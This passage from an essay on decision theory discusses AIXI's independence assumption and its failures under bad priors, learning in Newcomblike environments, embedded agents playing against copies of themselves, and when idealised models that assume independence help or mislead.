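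Whether such a problem is fair depends partly on what the agent can control. Opening an envelope is an act, and so is asking how many pages a colleague's paper has before agreeing to read it. If the agent knows that looking will end the relationship, CDT, EDT and FDT can all recommend not looking, and the payoffs depend only on what she does. Jordan and colleagues' first game works this way, because participants chose whether to find out the cost.

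Hesitating and blushing are different because she may be unable to stop them. If these signs correctly show that she would defect under strong temptation, a defender of fair problems can say that the observer is responding to her predicted acts, as Newcomb's predictor does. But suppose she always checks how much she would sacrifice by helping, and always helps anyway. If an observer leaves because most people who check are unreliable, he is wrong about her, and she loses the relationship because of how she decides rather than what she would do.

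## AIXI: an ideal agent modelled as standing outside its world

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that contain hostile opponents, and learns from experience which one it is in. Someone new to a group could similarly consider every set of rules the group might have and learn what its members punish. No real machine could compute AIXI exactly, but Hutter meant it as a standard for judging real ones. If any agent could make the best decisions regardless of what others punish, AIXI would be a natural candidate.

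### How AIXI chooses

In each round, AIXI performs an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment, written ν, gives the probability of each possible percept after every history of actions and percepts.

First, AIXI needs a prior, which gives every computable environment a weight w(ν) above zero. A common choice is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

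where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program.

AIXI then updates these weights as percepts arrive. Suppose the simpler environment gave the latest percept a probability of 0.1 and the other gave it 0.8. The simpler one had eight times the weight but gave the percept only an eighth of the probability, so their weights are now equal.

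Finally, AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less. If V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, AIXI starts with the policy that maximises

Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. After each percept it does the same with the updated weights.

The independence assumption is that an environment can respond only to the agent's actions. It can respond to all of the agent's past actions, so it may contain an opponent like Grim, who punishes one defection forever. But it cannot inspect the policy that produced those actions, and nothing that happens in it can alter that policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the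 game is simulating him.

AIXI therefore keeps Savage's assumption while allowing actions to influence what happens. Each environment is a dependency hypothesis, because it specifies what would follow from any series of actions. The agent's choices do not affect which environment is true, and they are not evidence about it either, since AIXI changes the environments' weights only in response to percepts.

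Hutter proved that if the true environment is computable, AIXI eventually predicts the results of its own policy accurately. He also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. By construction, no policy has a higher average reward across these environments when they are weighted by AIXI's prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence.

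### A prior that makes AIXI follow any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that these results are much weaker than they look. They take any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, and any ordinary prior, whose combined predictions they call ξ. They then describe an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it enters what they call hell, where it receives a reward of 0 in every later round.

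Their "dogmatic" prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The weights need not add up to 1, because only their ratio matters. As long as the agent follows π, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so no experience can change the ratio, and the agent always gives the threat of hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

If ε is 0.01, the probability that the threat is real is about 99%. An agent that departs from π gets nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so departing is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Following π is worth whatever it would be worth under ξ. The agent therefore keeps following π unless that value falls to about 0.01 or below.

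An agent with this prior can do worse than one that guesses at random. Suppose it earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly and 0 for each wrong one, and π gets every third digit right. The agent will stick to π and average 1/3, whereas tossing a coin would average 1/2. It updates and calculates expected reward correctly, but the threat in its prior keeps it from trying anything else, so it never discovers that the threat is empty.

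A bad prior does less harm in pure prediction than it does to AIXI, because a forecaster sees the next digit whatever she guessed, while AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. A forecaster with a bad prior therefore makes only a limited number of errors because of it.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to find a general rule that excludes such priors. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the universal Turing machine that runs it, and a suitable language can make the threatening environment very simple. One possible rule is that short programs must be able to translate between the chosen language and some reference language. But running the reference language's programs in the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. Translation in the other direction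 takes more bits if π is complicated, so the rule would be least effective against simple dogmas like "do nothing". The rule also doesn't specify which reference language to use.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from any other policy. If a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one, the two policies would have to act differently after some history that both could have produced. For example, after ten rounds π might press the left button and the rival the right one.

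An environment could produce the percepts of those ten rounds and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left, and 0 forever if it presses right. Here π does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of π. Its program needs to store only ten rounds of percepts and one action, so the environment is computable even if π as a whole is not. Since π could be any policy, the same proof applies to an agent that always does nothing.

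AIXI also cannot do at least as well as every other agent in every environment. Whatever AIXI does first, some environment gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other first action. The adversary in Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof similarly punishes a first move forever.

AIXI still has the highest average reward under its own prior, but another prior can reverse the ranking. If a prior assigns the environment just described a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε and every policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The proposal to compare decision theories by weighting every problem had the same difficulty, because the result depended on how common Newcomb's Revenge was.

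More exploration would help an agent overcome a bad prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that sometimes explores even when it believes another action would be better. In every computable environment, whatever its prior, its average shortfall from the best reward achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. An agent caught in a trap with low rewards and no way out can therefore meet this standard perfectly. BayesExp must also take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous.

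Leike and Hutter mention one kind of environment in which ordinary Bayesian agents do learn to act optimally, provided that they look further ahead as time passes. Roughly, it is one where the agent can always get from any situation to any other. This resembles the earlier result about adversaries with short memories. In both cases no mistake is permanent, so the agent can safely experiment.

### When rewards depend on the policy

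The difficulties described so far arise for AIXI in environments that respond only to its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that also respond to the agent's policy. In one example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars could have each car choose at random every day between careful and aggressive driving. It might find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. During this trial, other drivers can't tell how a given car will drive that day. But if the manufacturer then makes the cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut them off more often, which makes journeys longer still and removes some of the safety benefit.

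Bell and colleagues call such a problem a Newcomblike decision process. The reward and the next state can depend both on the agent's action and on the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows these probabilities but not which action the agent will take. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor puts 10 in that box with probability p. The other box always holds 5.

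- Taking one box is worth 10p on average.
- Taking both boxes is worth 10p + 5.
- The policy as a whole is worth p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

Bell and colleagues examine how a common type of learning program would behave here. The program keeps an estimate of the average reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. Whatever its current policy, taking both boxes pays more, so the program learns to do this more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the program's earnings fall towards 5.

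They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is among the best available given that the agent follows that policy. This is a version of the test that Jeffrey applied to acts. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually stops choosing actions it considers worse. If it settled on a policy that used an inferior action, it would learn that the action was inferior and stop choosing it. One-boxing fails the test because two-boxing yields 5 more even when the agent always takes one box. The learner therefore cannot settle on one-boxing, even though it is the best policy.

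A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In the problem known as Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the man. Suppose escaping is worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. If the man stays with probability p, he escapes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. That policy is worth 5 and is the only ratifiable one. But a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never chooses with equal odds, so it cannot settle on any policy.

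A learner can also settle on a policy that earns less than it could. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If the opponent always uses the same policy as the learner, always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, even though B earns half as much.

These failures depend on what the predictor knows. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process can represent Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. A learner would then usually find the million after taking one box, so it would learn to one-box, as EDT advises.

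### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI has a more basic difficulty with agents that reason as it does. Its policy is not computable, so its hypotheses may not include an environment that contains another AIXI or a perfect model of this one. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put the agent back into its world. Their "joint AIXI" assumes that a single program generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions.

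When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that made that action likely. It therefore treats its actions as evidence about the world and follows a form of evidential decision theory (EDT).

Wyeth and Hutter test the model in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. However long the pattern has lasted, the probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1.

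Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem, because "the reward equals the action" is one of its hypotheses about the environment, no matter how the agent chooses its actions. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also account for the actions, and no program can generate the troublesome series.

Normalising the predictor's probabilities, a small change that rescales them to add up to 1, removes this failure. The probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If the predictor gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, the remaining 0.3 is the chance that nothing follows. Normalising changes the two probabilities to 6/7 and 1/7. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalised probabilities, the model learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this result extends to environments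 with random outcomes, but the question is open.

In both results, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, because they found no useful guarantee about the actions joint AIXI would choose itself. Joint AIXI might never produce the series of actions that confuses it, so neither result settles how it would behave in practice.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also have agents predict their own actions together with their percepts. Each hypothesis of such an "embedded" agent describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent can therefore consider that another player may resemble it, and treat its own choice as evidence of what that player will do.

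They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself cooperates for the same reason as an EDT agent facing her psychological twin.

Now suppose the agent is unsure whether the other player is a copy, and let c be the probability that he is. If he is not, his policy is an independent draw from some range of policies. Cooperating earns the agent 1 point more than defecting if the other player is a copy, and 1 point less if he isn't, whatever he does. The agent therefore cooperates if c is above 1/2.

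If the game is repeated, the agent can learn about the other player from past moves. Meulemans and colleagues assume that it cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to cooperate for the sake of future rewards. A copy always makes the same moves as the agent. An independent player does so only with some probability m, which falls as the number of matching moves grows. If α is the probability of a copy at the start, then

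c = α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

The table shows an example in which α is 0.2 and m halves in each of the first three rounds.

| Rounds in which both have defected | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 50% | Defect (tie) |
| 3 | 1/8 | 67% | Cooperate |

Two such agents defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever, because every further matching move makes it more likely that the other player is a copy. If the other player is independent and defects in the fourth round, the agent loses a point, learns that it isn't facing a copy, and goes back to defecting.

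The result depends on the prior. Suppose one-tenth of the independent players would defect forever against someone who always defects. Then m cannot fall below 0.1 while both players defect, and two agents that start with α below 1/11 never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α on grounds of simplicity. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent has to describe that agent only once, so it is about half as long as a program for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

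Meulemans and colleagues show that a conventional agent can also learn to cooperate without dropping the independence assumption, if it takes seriously the possibility that its own move causes the other player to make the same one. That belief is false, since neither player can affect the other's current move, but their moves always match, so neither will observe anything that refutes it. The embedded agent cooperates without a mistaken belief about causes.

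### Equilibria between dependent agents

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because that concept assumes the other player's choice stays the same when one player switches. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative called a dependency equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over the combinations of acts the players might choose. Every act with positive probability must give its player the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities of the others' acts given that she chooses it.

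For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ. Given either player's act, the other is certain to do the same, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium in the limit as δ goes to zero. The small δ is necessary because a probability conditional on an act is undefined if the act has probability zero.

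Meulemans and colleagues adapt this idea to agents that choose policies. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to the policies the agents actually follow, and all the agents share one account of how the others' choices would differ if one agent acted differently. Cooperating can be an equilibrium if that account links the two prisoners' choices, but only defecting can be one if it treats them as independent. Causal and evidential theorists would disagree about which account to use, so the definition does not settle their dispute.

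In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy must instead be best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs must correctly predict what happens when everyone follows their policies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". In the simplest case, this means that each agent's prior gives positive weight to the universe it is actually in, including its own policy and the other agents' policies. The agents must also give every possible history a positive probability, so that they can evaluate acts they do not expect to choose.

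The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players each consider a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out the best response. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and perhaps his best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that can change the first player's best response again, and the process can keep repeating. Meulemans and colleagues cite work by the economist John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, on how hard the condition is to satisfy when players consider a wide range of hypotheses.

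One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even when those programs consult the same device. A version of AIXI with access to this oracle can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to embedded agents and construct an alternative to the oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent approach, but point out that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power.

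Even a grain of truth does not guarantee good results, because it ensures only that an agent will eventually predict what happens if it keeps to its policy, not what would happen if it departed from it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent believes that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, as AIXI does under the dogmatic prior. An agent that does nothing forever could then be in equilibrium, since it would correctly predict everything it sees and never test its belief that acting would be disastrous.

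## Whether models that assume independence help or mislead

AIXI is not part of the world it acts on, and Savage's model gives each state a probability that doesn't depend on the act. Neither assumption is true of a real agent, whose habits and reputation are part of the world that others respond to. But a false assumption can be harmless. A physicist who ignores air resistance can accurately predict how long a dropped hammer takes to reach the floor, but will be badly wrong about a feather. Decision theorists disagree about whether assuming independence leads to small errors about real choices, as with the hammer, or large ones, as with the feather.

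### What the simplified models do well

Jessica Hullman's *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) defends decision theory as a benchmark rather than a description of how people think. Researchers specify a decision problem, work out how well an ideal agent could do with the available information, and compare people's performance with that upper limit.

The first walker's utilities are 5 with her umbrella in any weather, 10 without it on a dry day and 0 without it in the rain. The probability of rain is 0.6, so without a forecast she can average at most 5. If she follows a forecast that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, she takes the umbrella on the 56% of days when it predicts rain and stays dry without it on the 32% of days when it correctly predicts dry weather. Her average is then 0.56 × 5 + 0.32 × 10 = 6. A real walker who averages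 5.5 has therefore gained half of the forecast's possible benefit, whether or not she calculated anything.

Hullman says critics who object that people are not rational confuse a standard with a description. If researchers can't agree on someone's utilities, they can try several sets and compare the results. A commenter on the post had modelled salmon fisheries in British Columbia using very uncertain estimates of fish numbers. Someone at a meeting called the model worthless for that reason, but the commenter thought managing the fishery without a model would require even more guesswork. Another commenter warned that a model based on so little data can easily make people overconfident.

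An upper limit is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time and half the people who meet it take one box, so the opaque box is full half the time. A researcher who treats that probability as independent of the choice will calculate that nobody can average more than $501,000, but one-boxers average $990,000. A causal theorist would say the researcher should have compared people who faced the same boxes, but would agree that $501,000 is not a limit on what one-boxers earn.

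Engineers also build systems that assume independence. In a Markov decision process, the next situation and the reward depend only on the present situation and the action, not on how the agent came to choose that action. This assumption makes efficient learning algorithms possible, and many video games satisfy it exactly. Some of these algorithms also work tolerably well in robotics, where the assumption is only roughly true. For instance, how a robot's motors wear out may depend on its past movements, but this hardly affects the next step it should take.

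### What the separation leaves out

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, like the player to whom Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI. He can hold every possible game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the real world, and her decision is a fact about that world like any other. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and it may include copies of her or people who can predict her.

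Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand Alexei, because AIXI is a good theoretical model of him, and they want a similar understanding of Emmy. They think her position causes trouble even without a predictor. Suppose a program that knows its own code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it searches for proofs about its actions. It takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields nothing", and otherwise it takes the $10. If the program searches for long enough, it finds a proof of this statement, even though the statement looks plainly false.

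To see why, suppose such a proof exists. The program would find it and take the $5, making the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count "if the program takes $10, it gets nothing" as true whenever the program doesn't take the $10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The program therefore takes the $5 without testing what taking the $10 would bring.

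Demski and Garrabrant argue that replacing the program's perfect self-knowledge with a little uncertainty often doesn't help. A program that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty can also cause new mistakes. An agent might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, conclude that turning right would mean it had gone insane, and so always turn left. They suggest making the agent try each action occasionally, so that it can learn the real consequences if it faces similar choices often enough.

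People take the $10 without difficulty, and a model that puts the chooser outside the world predicts this correctly. But the model assumes she can sensibly compare an act she will perform with one she won't. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that is part of the world can do this.

### When a nearly true assumption is good enough

Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are simplifications for theorists' convenience, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids cannot be compressed. Independence seems to be a clear case, because nobody thinks a driver ought to make the chance of theft independent of whether she locks her car, whereas someone might think people ought to have consistent preferences.

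The assumption therefore needs the kind of justification that scientists give for their own assumptions. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, borrows three kinds from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. A modeller can argue that a simplification makes a negligible difference, restrict the model to cases where the difference is negligible, or adopt the simplification for now because the problem is too hard without it, hoping to remove it later. Demski and Garrabrant's argument mainly threatens the third justification, because they think nobody yet knows how to remove the separation between agent and world.

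Roussos recommends checking what happens when an assumption is slightly wrong, and gives an example from voting theory. A majority can prefer A to B while other majorities prefer B to C and C to A. Simulations by William Gehrlein suggested that such cycles become more likely as the number of voters grows, but they assumed that every ranking of the options was equally common. Christian List later proved that even slight deviations from this assumption, if they are systematic in a suitable way, make the probability of a cycle fall towards zero as the number of voters grows. The original result therefore depended on the assumption being exactly true.

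We can check independence in Newcomb's problem by varying the predictor's accuracy, q. By evidential reckoning, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth

(1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000.

One-boxing is therefore better when q × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, which gives EDT's threshold of 50.05%.

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
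|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to reverse the advice. The two options are equally good at the threshold, and the loss from ignoring the predictor rises steadily but quickly from there, by $20,000 for each percentage point of accuracy. The voting result, by contrast, changes abruptly.

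The threshold is low because the opaque box may hold far more money than the other box. Let d be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if she takes both. If the predictor is right with probability q, d equals 2q − 1. An evidential agent should take one box when d × L is greater than S, where L is the amount the opaque box may hold and S is the amount in the other box. If L is $1,000,000 and S is $1,000, d has to exceed only 0.001. If L were only $2,000, d would have to exceed 0.5, which requires a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time.

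In a large, anonymous market, a buyer can lose almost nothing by ignoring her effect on the price. In one example, flour starts at $2 a kilo, and each kilo she buys raises the price by 0.0002 cents. The flour is worth almost $4 a kilo to her at first, but its value falls by 10 cents with each kilo she buys. If she ignores her effect on the price, she buys 20 kilos. If she allowed for it, she would buy about 0.8 grams less and be better off by about 0.000003 cents. If her effect on the price were ten times as large, ignoring it would cost her about a hundred times as much, or 0.0003 cents.

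Her mistake is tiny because she can adjust the amount she buys, and a small departure from the best amount makes little difference. She also pays the higher price only on her own flour. But suppose she holds a contract that pays $1,000,000 if the price ends the day above $2. Without any extra purchase from her, the price is equally likely to end anywhere between $1.95 and $2.05. Buying another 20 kilos raises the price by 0.004 cents, which has a 1 in 2,500 chance of taking it past $2. The flour costs her about $40 but adds $400 to the expected value of the contract. Ignoring her effect on the price is now a serious mistake, even though that effect is as small as before.

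A causal theorist accepts both calculations about the flour, because buying it raises the price. She denies that the table for Newcomb's problem measures any mistake, because her dominance argument implies that one-boxing loses $1,000 however accurate the predictor is. Checking whether the error shrinks can therefore show when a dependence is too weak to matter, but only after people agree which dependences count.

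FDT may do worse than either theory on this kind of check. MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it leads to implausible discontinuities. One might arise in Wells's brain scan case. If the scan is 99% accurate, FDT presumably values taking one box at $979,000 more than taking both when the neural property is part of how people decide, but recommends taking both when the property is only a side effect. A small biological difference could therefore reverse the advice even if the scan were just as accurate. A defender could say that logical dependence comes in degrees, but would then need a theory of such dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit is missing.

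### The tickle defence

Even an evidential theorist can often ignore a correlation, because the agent may already know what produces it. Suppose a lesion gives people an urge to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. In a group of 1,000 people, half have the urge. The table shows how many people have the lesion.

| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the urge | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
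| People without the urge | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

In the whole group, smoking is a strong sign of the lesion. But someone who notices that she has the urge should put her chance of having the lesion at 90%, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then no further evidence of the lesion, so under EDT, as under CDT, she should smoke if she enjoys it.

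Philosophers call such an inner signal a "tickle", and this argument the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how Ellery Eells extended it to people who feel no urge. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the cause from her choice. In Newcomb's problem, she would then consider the opaque box equally likely to be full whichever choice she made, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

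*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* applies the defence to everyday life. Soares had argued that problems like Newcomb's are everywhere, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. A job candidate's temperament, for example, affects both how boldly she acts and how much the interviewer likes her. The essay replies that resolving to be bold helps her causally, by making her more confident. If she has not resolved to be bold and notices herself behaving shyly, one bold answer will not undo the impression she has already made. A poker player who controls her expression is likewise just influencing what her opponents see. The essay also does not count a case as Newcomblike if the remaining dependence is too weak to affect what the agent should do.

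How weak the correlation must be depends on the stakes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, d starts at 0.98, and the agent's self-knowledge must reduce it below 0.001, explaining away about 99.9% of the correlation, before EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, explaining away half of the correlation would be enough. The tickle defence is therefore most convincing in everyday cases with moderate stakes, and it needs almost perfect self-knowledge in the famous version of the problem.

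Skyrms raised a different difficulty, about how the agent acquires this self-knowledge. In his model, she leans further towards whichever choice currently looks better, and d shrinks as she becomes more certain of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, d is large, so taking one box looks better and she leans towards it. As she becomes nearly certain, d falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and she leans back. She gets stuck where the two options look equally good, almost sure that she will take one box. She settles on taking both boxes only if she was already close to that choice when she began.

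Huttegger answers that the agent has no reason to stop examining herself just because the options look equally good. If she continues, d keeps shrinking, taking both boxes looks better again, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take them. This works if her beliefs and desires account for her choice. It can fail if she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover herself. Huttegger says such a person does not see herself as acting with "integrity", because she believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and standard of choice affects what she does.

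David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent, who knows her own mind, could not face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, including those who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory also requires a lot of agents, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship, and that it is fair to compare the best version of each theory. That seems reasonable for comparing the theories as ideals, but it gives less help to a person who doesn't know her own motives and has to decide whether to take one box or both.

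### Advising, designing and judging

Wyeth's series of forum posts *Meta-theory of rationality* discusses when a theory is useful for building agents, describing them and becoming a better one, and whether the three answers need to be connected. Independence may likewise be a good assumption for giving advice but a poor one for designing an agent or judging whether someone was rational.

An adviser has to consider how the person she is advising will actually behave. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, notes that ideal rules of practical reasoning can have disastrous results for people who are not ideal. For example, a person with perfect self-control can safely go out for one drink, but someone who always has five should stay at home, even though going out for just one would be better than staying at home. Staffel shows that ideal rules for forming beliefs can also fail people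 who are not ideal. Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, goes further and argues that people should not imitate ideal deciders at all, because much of what those deciders do makes sense only for them. On this view, ideal deciders are useful for explaining real behaviour when the differences between them and us are small enough to ignore.

A designer can influence things that an adviser must take as given. Even a causal theorist would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction. For the same reason, she should build a one-boxing machine if the predictor will examine it before filling the boxes. The threshold of 50.05% then holds for both theories. If asked for advice after the boxes are filled, she will still recommend taking both.

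Wyeth classifies decision theories by what they are meant to choose. An action theory, such as CDT or the one behind AIXI, is for choosing the best action. A policy theory, such as FDT, is for choosing the best policy when the world may be able to read that policy. An agent theory is for choosing the best physical agent to build, given constraints such as limited computing power. CDT and FDT answer different questions, but they can still conflict because a person's decisions normally serve shared purposes. If Monday's best plan is to take one box on Tuesday, and Tuesday's best action is to take both, the person still needs a way to decide what to do on Tuesday.

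Wyeth proposes three tests of whether such a theory will be useful in practice:

- Arbitrary choices in its mathematics should make little difference.
- An agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified.
- There should be a version that a computer can improve through many small adjustments, as modern machine learning does.

Action theories do best on these tests, though a bad enough prior can ruin AIXI. Wyeth thinks FDT is probably correct where it applies but rarely improves on CDT unless agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly. The logical connection between complicated agents that merely resemble each other may be weak and hard to calculate. Agent theories do worst, because the best program for one machine may not run on another. However, these tests favour theories that people can already turn into working programs. Demski and Garrabrant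 could reply that a theory of Emmy would fail the tests today only because nobody has found it yet.

Designers also have reason to question the search for a theory that wins in all fair problems, because they need an agent that makes good trade-offs across the problems it will probably meet, fair or not. Suppose one design scores 100 in fair problems and 20 in unfair ones, while a more cautious design scores 90 and 80. The cautious design scores higher on average if more than one problem in seven is unfair, but anyone who tests only fair problems will choose the other. Defining a fair class can still help theorists prove what a design can do. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) applies a similar standard to EDT, arguing that its followers' wealth in Newcomb problems does not vindicate it because their success does not generalise.

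A test of a design can also go wrong by giving the agent false information. If every follower of causal decision theory (CDT) smokes, whether or not she has the lesion, then smoking is not a sign of the lesion among these people. A CDT agent who knows this can't consistently believe that the usual statistics apply to her, so if she is told that they do, she is misinformed. If she then does badly, the problem may be at fault rather than her decision theory.

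Someone judging whether a choice was rational likewise has to ask what the person could have known and whether the model suits her situation. Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, treats a domain of applicability as an essential part of any model, and Roussos adds that a counterexample counts directly against a model only if it falls within that domain. Newcomb's problem therefore shows that a judge needs some reason, beyond Savage's model itself, for applying it when a predictor is involved, but not that the model is wrong about choices such as whether to carry an umbrella.

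The judge's verdict can also differ from the designer's. Suppose a woman had good evidence that a predictor was only guessing, and took both boxes. CDT, EDT and FDT all count her choice as rational, even if the predictor was in fact right 60% of the time. But if people like her will keep meeting him, a designer should still want to correct their belief, because by EDT's calculation it has an expected cost of $199,000 each time.
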